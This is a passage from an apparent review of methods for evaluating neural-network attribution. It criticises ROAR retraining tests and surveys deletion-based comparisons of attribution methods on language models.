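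Retraining brings the altered images into the training distribution, but it also replaces the network that the attribution was meant to explain. If an attribution correctly credits the café's Celsius thermometer, ROAR scores it poorly because the retrained model can use the Fahrenheit one instead. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, so they test several removal levels.

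An example they use to support retraining has the same difficulty. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy quickly collapsed as they removed the other 12, so the bad ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

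But the same random noise affects all 16 features, and a linear model can use the other 12 to subtract this noise from the informative four. The trained model therefore relies on those 12 features, even though they contain no information about the label by themselves. Both tests were correct, but the one without retraining measured what the model relies on, while ROAR measured the information about the label in the data.

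ROAR also gives better scores to maps of certain shapes. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) randomly removed half of the pixels from a dataset of bird photographs and retrained a network. Its accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither kind of removal used information about the model, but scattered pixels are easier to reconstruct from their neighbours.

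Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from several attribution methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant meant to correct some of ROAR's problems. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar improvement for one method. An occlusion map made with large patches is already smooth, so ROAR would probably overrate it.

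A blurred map can still be more useful to a person. Rao and colleagues found that blurring Integrated Gradients maps greatly improved how well they located the correct photograph in an ordinary grid, probably because blurring averages out noise. A better ROAR result alone doesn't show whether blurring has made a map more useful.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another fault in ROAR, involving negative scores. Suppose part of a photograph of a kite adds 1 to the network's score for "kite" and 2 to its score for "parachute". This part lowers the probability of "kite", so its attribution is negative and ROAR leaves it in the image. The retrained network can then learn to recognise kites from that part, which makes a correct attribution look bad.

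One remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Another is to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and measure the remaining accuracy. Cai and colleagues also retrain only the network's final layer, using a tenth of the training images. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and keeps most of the original network, so it partly answers the objection that ROAR tests a different model.

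With these changes, Integrated Gradients came first among three gradient methods on three small datasets. Cai and colleagues treat this as support for the new test, because they expected that ranking on theoretical grounds. This reasoning is circular, since the test is meant to establish whether Integrated Gradients deserves its reputation. The test can at least produce results that contradict the expectation, as it did on Swin-T, a vision transformer, where Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random.

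They offer the function (x1 − x2)² at (1, 1) as one possible explanation. Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero because the output is zero everywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Leave-one-out gives each a score of −1 because removing either raises the output from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods, so their experiments don't show how occlusion would rank.

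### Comparisons on language models

Recent comparisons on language models mostly use deletion tests, often as two measures called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the output falls after removing the highest-scoring words, so higher values are better. Sufficiency is how much the output falls when only those words remain, so lower values are better.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applies these tests to 100 inputs for Tev1-0.8B, a small language model that makes decisions. LIME, Kernel SHAP and a related method called S1-SHAP all did better than leave-one-out on both tests and on the deletion curve. These three methods estimate their scores from runs with many words missing, and the tests also remove many words. The result therefore shows that leave-one-out is a poorer guide to the effect of removing groups of words,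 but not that it is wrong about any single word.

The form of removal mattered here too. On a task that compares two sentences, using a mask token lowered the comprehensiveness of S1-SHAP from 0.664 to 0.598, although leave-one-out still scored lower. S1-SHAP and Kernel SHAP were closer, and the result depended on which output was measured. Across four models, S1-SHAP was significantly better with log-odds, but the two were indistinguishable with probability.

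*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers a wider range of models, comparing occlusion with LIME and several other methods on six of them. Besides deletion tests, it uses infidelity, which measures the difference between the output change predicted by the scores and the actual change when the input is altered. Infidelity is similar to Sensitivity-n. The comparison uses only seven prompts, too few to establish a general ranking.

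In a long response, attribution scores can depend on which part of the output is being explained. Suppose a model writes "The winner was Marie Curie. Curie was born in Warsaw." If the analyst keeps the response fixed and scores only the word "Warsaw", deleting the document that named the winner may have little effect, because the response already contains the name.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence from the prompt through the text the model has already written. The researchers added such graphs to five existing attribution methods and tested them with deletion curves on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, using 500 examples from two datasets. The graphs improved the result in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11% overall and 16% on mathematics problems.
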